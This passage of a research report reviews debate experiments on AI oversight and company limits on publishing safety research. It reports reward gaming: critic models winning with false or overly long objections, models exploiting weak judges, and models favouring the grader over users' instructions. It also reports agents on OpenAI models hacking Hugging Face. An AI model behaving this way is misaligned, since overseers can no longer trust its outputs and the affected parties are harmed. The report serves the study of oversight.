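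| Qwen3.5 35B and Qwen3 4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The last two columns cover correct verdicts in transcripts the researchers reviewed. Debate helped three of the five pairs, mostly because judges approved fewer wrong answers. In those pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarized the critic's objection without testing it.

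Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe the same experiments in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post with examples of both outcomes. In one problem, a program must build a tree, a branching structure of n points, in which the sizes of all the branches add up to a given total. The proposer's program didn't reject totals that were too small. The judge approved it at first, but the critic then pointed out that the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. The judge worked out for itself that the minimum for three points is 5, so a requested total of 3 is impossible, and it changed its verdict.

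In one failed case, the critic correctly objected that a program gave the wrong output when n was 0. The judge wrongly claimed that the program treated 0 as a special case and approved the answer with high confidence. The judges used by Kenton and colleagues in 2024 had made the same kind of mistake.

The two conditions are plausible, but they are based on only five pairs. The three successful pairs were also the most capable, so general ability might explain the result. A summary that Elasky and colleagues later added to the post describes the finding as a capability threshold for judges, a stronger claim than the paper's evidence supports. The 14-point gain on code is partly due to a prompt that made judges too skeptical in consultancy. With a simpler prompt, the gain fell to 7.3 points, which is probably the better estimate.

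Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference in the successful pairs. For a single verdict, one critique worked as well as a full debate and used fewer resources.

### Judges who start with mistaken beliefs

Carro and colleagues had reason to expect that people's prior beliefs would affect how they judged debates. Their October 2026 study covered ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, with ten specific questions about each. Someone who thinks supersonic passenger aircraft never existed, for example, will probably believe that US policy in the 1970s funded early research rather than restricting an existing market. About half the judges in each condition began with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

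Each person judged one debate, with three turns of up to 100 words per side. With debate, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.028). People in the consultancy condition started higher, at 51.3 percent, and finished at 48.8 percent. The final scores differ by about nine points, so debate's advantage over consultancy looks smaller than the 16-point rise suggests. The 507 participants were spread across five experiments, so each condition had far fewer people.

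Combining several people's judgments helped more. When groups voted after the debate, with more weight given to confident members' votes, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Group discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy further.

The paper's title states that weaker AI models do not correct their judgments through debate, but the results were mixed. Most of the commercial models already answered at least 85 percent of the questions correctly, probably because the facts were in their training data, so they had little room to improve. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent after it read the debates. When the researchers told judges to start from an assigned belief that was false half the time, debate significantly improved the judgments of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Requiring three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to agree made their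 verdicts less accurate.

### Where the evidence on debate stands

The evidence that debate helps a judge is strongest when debaters have a document that the judge can't see. When the judge can see everything, debate seems to work only if the debaters are better than the judge at the task and the judge can still check what they say. Three separate groups found results consistent with this, though they measured ability differently and none varied the gap in ability while keeping everything else the same. People may benefit from debate more than weak AI judges do, since they gained from it in Carro and colleagues' study, but that test involved facts rather than long chains of reasoning.

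Better verdicts matter most if they lead to better-trained models, and the main evidence on whether they do comes from a company. In the 2026 Google DeepMind experiment, debate kept the Gemini model from exploiting its judge only after Kenton and colleagues limited the critic to 150 words or fewer. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time because the judge favored length. The limit fixed this but left the critic less room to explain a complicated flaw.

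The same experiment suggests that rebuttals may be useful in training even if they don't change any verdicts. The model learned to exploit the judge's errors sooner when the judge was weaker, but adding a round in which the model answered its critic offset this. Elasky and colleagues had left open the possibility that rebuttals matter in training, which their own experiments could not test.

A similar training experiment went less well. According to Kenton and colleagues, Wells and colleagues (2026) trained an open-weight Qwen model and its answers became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with false objections. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the mathematics problems were too easy for the model, which led Wells and colleagues to restrict its reasoning. Both experiments used problems with known answers, so it is still unknown whether debate would improve training on a research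 plan or a policy report.

### Money, models and personal contacts

The experimental studies by outside groups needed fairly little from the companies whose models they used.

| Study | Funding | Models | Earlier work it used | Researchers thanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues (2024) | Google DeepMind employed the authors | Gemini, Gemma, GPT-3.5 | NYU's consultancy, UCL's prompts | Khan, Michael, Rein, Arnesen and others |
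| Engels and colleagues | US National Science Foundation | Commercial and open-weight models | Google DeepMind's debate setup | None |
| Elasky and colleagues | Coefficient Giving, API credits from Thinking Machines | Claude, Gemini, Qwen, gpt-oss | NYU's debate code, open consultancy | Michael, Wen and others |
| Carro and colleagues | A Brazilian AI governance center, the Kairos Pathfinder Program, Anthropic API credits | Claude, GPT, Gemini, open-weight models | Debate and consultancy designs from NYU and UCL | None |

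The table also shows that two of the studies didn't rely entirely on published work. Kenton and colleagues thanked people from both the NYU and UCL debate teams. Khan's team privately told Kenton's team how it had ordered the answers shown to judges, and that it had left out MMLU's business ethics questions because they lacked clearly right and wrong answers. Such details can affect a result, and a group without that contact might have had to guess them.

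Elasky and colleagues talked with Michael and Wen, who had both worked on joint projects with Anthropic researchers. They also thanked an unnamed mentor, so they may have had closer ties to a company or program than the paper shows. They built their software from Arnesen's public NYU code, which they could have obtained without any personal contact.

The MIT and Carro studies are clearer examples of independent work. Carro and colleagues used API credits from Anthropic, but received them through an award from Zurich AI Safety, which had selected their project for its Swiss AI Safety Day.

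## What publication limits would do to joint research

Engels and colleagues could base their debate game on Google DeepMind's because the company had let Kenton and colleagues publish the setup. A company that wanted to keep such information from its competitors could limit publication in four ways:

- a delay, after which the results come out in full
- silence about the company's own results, while outside researchers can still publish theirs
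- company approval, without which a joint paper can't come out
- no release of any results, whether the company's own or joint

A publication delay makes personal contacts more valuable. Khan's team at UCL began comparing debate with consultancy only days before NYU published the same comparison, so hearing about NYU's work early saved the team little time. If NYU had needed to wait six months to publish, Khan's team would have been half a year ahead of any group that relied on published papers. Six months is also longer than a fellowship at Anthropic. A fellow who finished a paper on the last day would have no public paper from the fellowship to show employers for half a year.

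If a company withheld its results, outsiders could still test oversight methods on open-weight models, but they would no longer learn how those methods work on the company's best models. For example, only Anthropic could find out that EM Posterior, a label-correcting method that worked on small Qwen models, gave no clear gain on Claude Sonnet 4. Without that result, an outside group might have spent months improving the method.

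A company that can block publication can approve most papers and still mislead readers. Suppose joint teams run 20 experiments on an oversight method, each reported in its own paper, and the method works in 10 and fails in 10. The company approves all the successes and four of the failures. Readers see 14 papers, and the method seems to work 71 percent of the time instead of 50, even if every paper is accurate.

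If nothing from a project is published, outside researchers can help the company but not one another. Others may not know that the project existed, so they can't ask about it or avoid repeating it.

### What the companies do now

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists, reported that the company had made it harder to publish research, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Papers on generative AI that DeepMind considers strategic must wait six months, and researchers often need to persuade several staff members that a paper should be published. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reproduces a passage in which one researcher could not imagine the company now releasing the transformer papers, in which Google researchers introduced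 the design behind today's language models.

According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said that DeepMind had gone beyond delaying papers and had held back work showing weak performance by Google's own models, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's. Such a practice would be especially damaging in scalable oversight, where a useful finding is often that a model fooled its overseer. A person close to DeepMind told the Financial Times that the company did not block papers on security flaws, and published them after giving the affected developer time to fix the problem. It is less clear that this exception would cover a finding that people approve more of a model's wrong answers after training.

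DeepMind still publishes research on oversight. Kenton and colleagues' 2026 paper on debate training came out after the new rules and included an awkward result, in which the critic won by writing ever longer objections. One paper can't show how many others the company held back, or how long it delayed this one.

The rules may also have led staff to leave DeepMind. Fortune (2026) reported that analysts at Zeki, a firm that tracks AI researchers' careers, linked DeepMind's losses to its tighter publication rules. But in Zeki's figures, 25 percent of the people who left DeepMind in the previous 12 months went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. These companies also keep much of their own research private, so pay or the work itself may explain the moves just as well as the publication rules do.

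Anthropic and OpenAI still publish oversight research, often with code, but they withhold other information that bears on safety. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons: some of the information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also has a section on publishing and redacting the company's risk reports, which are separate from its research papers.

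In the fall of 2026, the nonprofit METR used internal data and staff interviews to assess how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic let it publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence it had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers.

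Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended this decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speedup would give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster and so worsen the risks METR was worried about.

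The argument for limiting publication could extend to oversight research, because some of it now uses the same tools. A detailed account of how to run agents that improve training methods might also help a competitor automate other work. Anthropic has not applied the argument to this research so far, since it released code with both of its 2026 studies of research agents.

### What universities need and what they refuse

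A doctoral student has to write a thesis that examiners can read and that usually becomes public. Hiring and promotion committees later judge researchers largely by their publications. A student can recover from one delayed paper, but a student whose main project is never published may have little to submit and nothing to show an employer. Professors who accept secret work for their students therefore risk the students' careers as well as their own.

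Many universities refuse to let sponsors veto publication. Stanford's policy on openness in research, for example, bars research programs that require secrecy, with limited exceptions. A sponsor may briefly delay publication to apply for patents or comment on a manuscript, provided the university has no reason at the start to expect the sponsor to try to suppress the paper or force substantial changes. The sponsor can ask for changes, but the researchers decide whether to make them.

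American universities also have a legal reason to insist on the freedom to publish. US export controls restrict the transfer of some technology abroad, and sharing controlled technology with a foreign student inside the US can also count as an export. Section 734.8 of the Export Administration Regulations exempts technology and software that researchers produce through fundamental research and intend to publish. Fundamental research here means research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which they have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons.

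The regulation allows a sponsor to review a paper before publication for certain narrow purposes. The sponsor may check that the paper won't compromise patent rights, if this causes only a temporary delay. It may also check that the researchers have not accidentally revealed proprietary information it gave them. If the sponsor had a general right to stop the paper, the results would fall outside the exemption. The university might then have to work out whether each foreign member of the laboratory needs a license.

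A six-month wait to preserve a competitive lead serves neither of the two permitted purposes, so the results would probably not qualify for the exemption during the wait, though they could once the restriction ended. The exemption also doesn't cover controlled technology that a company supplies at the start of a project.

The legal risk is small for much oversight research. Transcripts of debates about science fiction stories are unlikely to need an export license whether or not anyone publishes them. The risk would be greater in a project that used a company's unpublished training methods, and the company would also most want a veto over publication there.

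These protections have a large gap because they mainly cover research a university conducts or contracts it signs. Much of the joint work on oversight has been arranged with individuals. A student who joins MATS or the Anthropic Fellows Program does so personally, and a professor on leave works for the company as an employee. NYU could refuse a research contract that gave Anthropic a veto, but that would not necessarily give Bowman the right to publish what he learns at Anthropic. A company that found university rules inconvenient could hire researchers instead of sponsoring their laboratories.

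### Evidence from other industry-funded research

Blumenthal and colleagues (1997) surveyed life scientists at the 50 US universities that received the most money from the National Institutes of Health. Of the 3,394 people they contacted, 2,167 replied. Of those who replied, 19.8 percent had delayed publishing results by more than six months at least once in the previous three years. Their reasons included applying for patents, protecting a scientific lead and slowing the spread of unwelcome results. Some respondents (8.9 percent) had refused to share results with other university scientists.

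Researchers with industry ties were more likely to report long delays (odds ratio 1.34), and the association was much stronger for those involved in commercializing their own research (odds ratio 3.15). If a scientist with neither connection had a 15 percent chance of a long delay, the chance would be about 19 percent for one with industry ties and about 36 percent for one commercializing their own research.

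That difference is relevant to joint roles because an outsider with free API credits from a company resembles the scientist with industry support, while a professor who also works for the company, and may own shares in it, is closer to the scientist who is commercializing a discovery. The comparison is loose, because the survey relied on scientists' own accounts and could not establish that commercial ties caused the delays. Life scientists also often wait to publish until a patent application is filed, whereas AI companies protect many of their training methods by keeping them secret, with no set end date.

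In *Delay and secrecy*, Czarnitzki, Grimpe and Toole (2015) addressed one weakness of such comparisons, which is that scientists who attract company money may differ from their colleagues, perhaps because they work on more marketable problems. Using survey data on individual academics in Germany, they adjusted for this selection and still found that industry sponsorship was associated with more delay and more secrecy. The finding probably applies to a laboratory that depends on a company's money or data, but it applies less well to MATS fellows, whose stipends don't come from the company that employs their mentor.

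A study of research on laboratory mice helps show what happens to researchers outside the arrangement, which the two surveys do not. DuPont controlled two techniques for engineering mice and had imposed conditions on academics who wanted to use them, including limits on sharing the animals. In 1998 and 1999 it signed agreements with the National Institutes of Health that made access much easier. In *Of Mice and Academics* (2016), Murray, Aghion and colleagues compared how later research that built on these mice changed after the agreements with how research that built on unaffected mice changed, so that a general rise in mouse research would not distort the result.

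Easier access brought in researchers who had not worked with the mice before, and they explored a wider range of questions. Scientists did not create fewer new engineered mice, though easier access might have weakened their incentive to make them. Much of the gain came from people nobody would have thought to invite. A company that chose its fellows and advisers well could keep many capable outsiders informed, but it could not choose people who would become interested in a problem only after reading about it.

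The papers describing the mice were already public, so this is evidence about access to research materials more than about publication. The closest equivalents in oversight research are open-weight models, code and data. If companies did not publish their own results but open-weight models remained available, the field would lose less than mouse researchers did under DuPont's conditions. A mouse is also less dangerous if misused than some AI methods might be, and the study provides no evidence on McCandlish's worry that publishing would speed up competitors.

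### What outside evaluators negotiated

The most detailed public terms for joint work cover outside evaluation rather than university research. In September 2026, after autonomous agents running on OpenAI's models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their offices. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI agreed days later.

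The negotiations were harder than these statements suggested. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the talks said Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on October 5. By October 8, Anthropic had apparently become more flexible with some evaluators. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. An existing contract that Reuters saw barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

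Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the three tiers of access that Anthropic announced on October 15. OpenAI signed its own agreements in November. Two of the four organizations it chose, Apollo Research and Transluce, which study how AI models behave, published the main terms of their agreements.

| Agreement | Can the company stop the report? | What it can remove | What the evaluator can disclose about the limits |
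|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, lowest tier (SecureBio) | Yes, the evaluator needs approval | Not specified | Not specified |
| Anthropic, middle tier | No | Some information | Can publicly challenge redactions |
| Anthropic, highest tier (METR) | No | Narrow categories of information | Can publicly challenge redactions without revealing their content |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | No | Confidential information, but not a finding simply because it is unfavorable | How redactions and refused confirmations affect its conclusions |
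| OpenAI and Transluce | No, but nothing about internal-only models can appear | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

The last column is the most useful model for joint research. In the example of 20 experiments, readers who saw only 14 papers couldn't tell that the success rate was inflated. If the researchers could say that the company had withheld six papers, readers could work out that the true rate was between 10 out of 20, if all six were failures, and 16 out of 20, if all six were successes. A right to disclose that papers were withheld keeps readers from mistaking the published results for the full set, even though the missing results stay unpublished.

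Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists other protections. The nonprofit takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. It can appeal disputes over redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the complete report. A university contract could include a similar right of appeal, preferably to someone outside the company. Time limits would also help, because OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* allows for delays before publication, and a delay with no fixed end could become a veto.

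Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain the limits of Apollo's work as essential to its agreement with OpenAI. But the six-person team can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. The team has no access to OpenAI's internal messaging, and OpenAI must approve in advance which employees the team can talk to freely. Critics objected to the limits on whom evaluators may talk to. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that employees help evaluators find their blind spots (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that evaluators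 can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed OpenAI's choice of organizations but concluded that the terms fell short of its chief executive's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

An evaluator's report on a company's safety can be useful even if readers see only its conclusions and a description of what the company removed, but a research paper on a new training method is much less useful without the method. If a company had redacted the reward formula and the judge's training from Arnesen and colleagues' debate paper, readers would still have learned that debate training helped, but they couldn't have repeated the experiment or found out why it worked.

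The fourth organization, Goodfire, has the arrangement closest to ordinary joint research. Its staff will study the internal workings of OpenAI's models during training. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, their findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of them.

### Whether insiders could keep outside research going

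If a company stopped publishing its own oversight results but kept its mentors, fellows and part-time professors, outsiders might still do useful work, because people who know both sides can share their judgment without sharing data. NYU and Anthropic worked from a private research agenda in 2023, before either had results to publish. A mentor who knows that a method failed on the company's models could suggest another project, which fellows could complete and publish because they mostly use open-weight models.

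Anthropic says it can't publish everything, so it gives a few outside evaluators deep access and has them report the evidence and their conclusions. Apollo's earlier research with OpenAI suggests that company involvement doesn't always suppress unwelcome results. One of their joint studies found that as reinforcement learning progressed, models could increasingly favor what the grader would reward over users' instructions.

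But a company that wants to hide a result will also limit what its employees can say about it. A mentor can hardly steer five fellows away from the same idea without revealing that it failed. Confidentiality rules can apply even between close colleagues. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, METR's researchers on other Anthropic projects can't see the work of the six METR staff inside the company. Reuters reported that the companies had also discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two AI companies at once. If companies applied similar rules to professors, a joint role would lose most of its value to the university.

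How much publication limits would hurt joint research depends partly on the subject. A mentor can explain why a judge should not see the story, or why consultancy is an easy method to beat, without revealing secrets. This kind of advice helped several of the debate projects, and mentors could still give it under strict confidentiality. They could not share whether a method works on a large commercial model, and outsiders can't learn that from experiments on open-weight models either.

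A rule against publishing would also limit how many people knew the companies' current methods. Anthropic's fellowship and MATS have trained hundreds of people, so the informed group would not be tiny, but it would leave out groups like the one at MIT, which worked from a published design. Such groups could still use older papers, open-weight models and paid access to commercial ones. But the older designs would become less relevant as companies changed their methods, and new groups would have no way to learn what had replaced them. The study of mice suggests that these newcomers are the most likely to try something different.

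One clear advantage of private access is that people checking results can request and see evidence unavailable to readers of a finished report. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They noticed gaps in the data they had received, returned twice and obtained a fuller set of transcripts only on the last visit.

The same investigation shows the weakness of relying on insiders. METR and Redwood said they changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, though they stood by their findings and said nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They also said the risk of discouraging companies from inviting evaluators had influenced what they wrote and redacted. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation organization Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something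 up for their privileged access. A professor whose students depend on a company's models would be in much the same position.

Cotra (2026) raised a more basic objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, arguing that the field can't develop the standards it lacks if it has to rely on judgments whose evidence nobody else can see. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an advanced AI system might try to escape human control, and it is hard to tell whether good scores on alignment tests mean only that a model has learned to pass them. An auditor therefore can't yet check a company's claim against an agreed standard, as one could in a mature field.

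In its assessment of Anthropic, for example, METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to combine it. Other specialists might have interpreted it differently, but they can't see it. McCandlish would reply that publishing the evidence has its own dangers, which is a serious objection for details that would speed up AI development. The objection is much weaker for most oversight research, because a competitor would learn little about building a stronger model from a list of the ways a judge was fooled or a negative result on Claude.

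Oversight research has already needed checking by people outside the collaboration that produced it. Chandna and colleagues could find the flaws in the 2024 paper on RLHF because its code was public, and readers could use the same code to assess the authors' defense.
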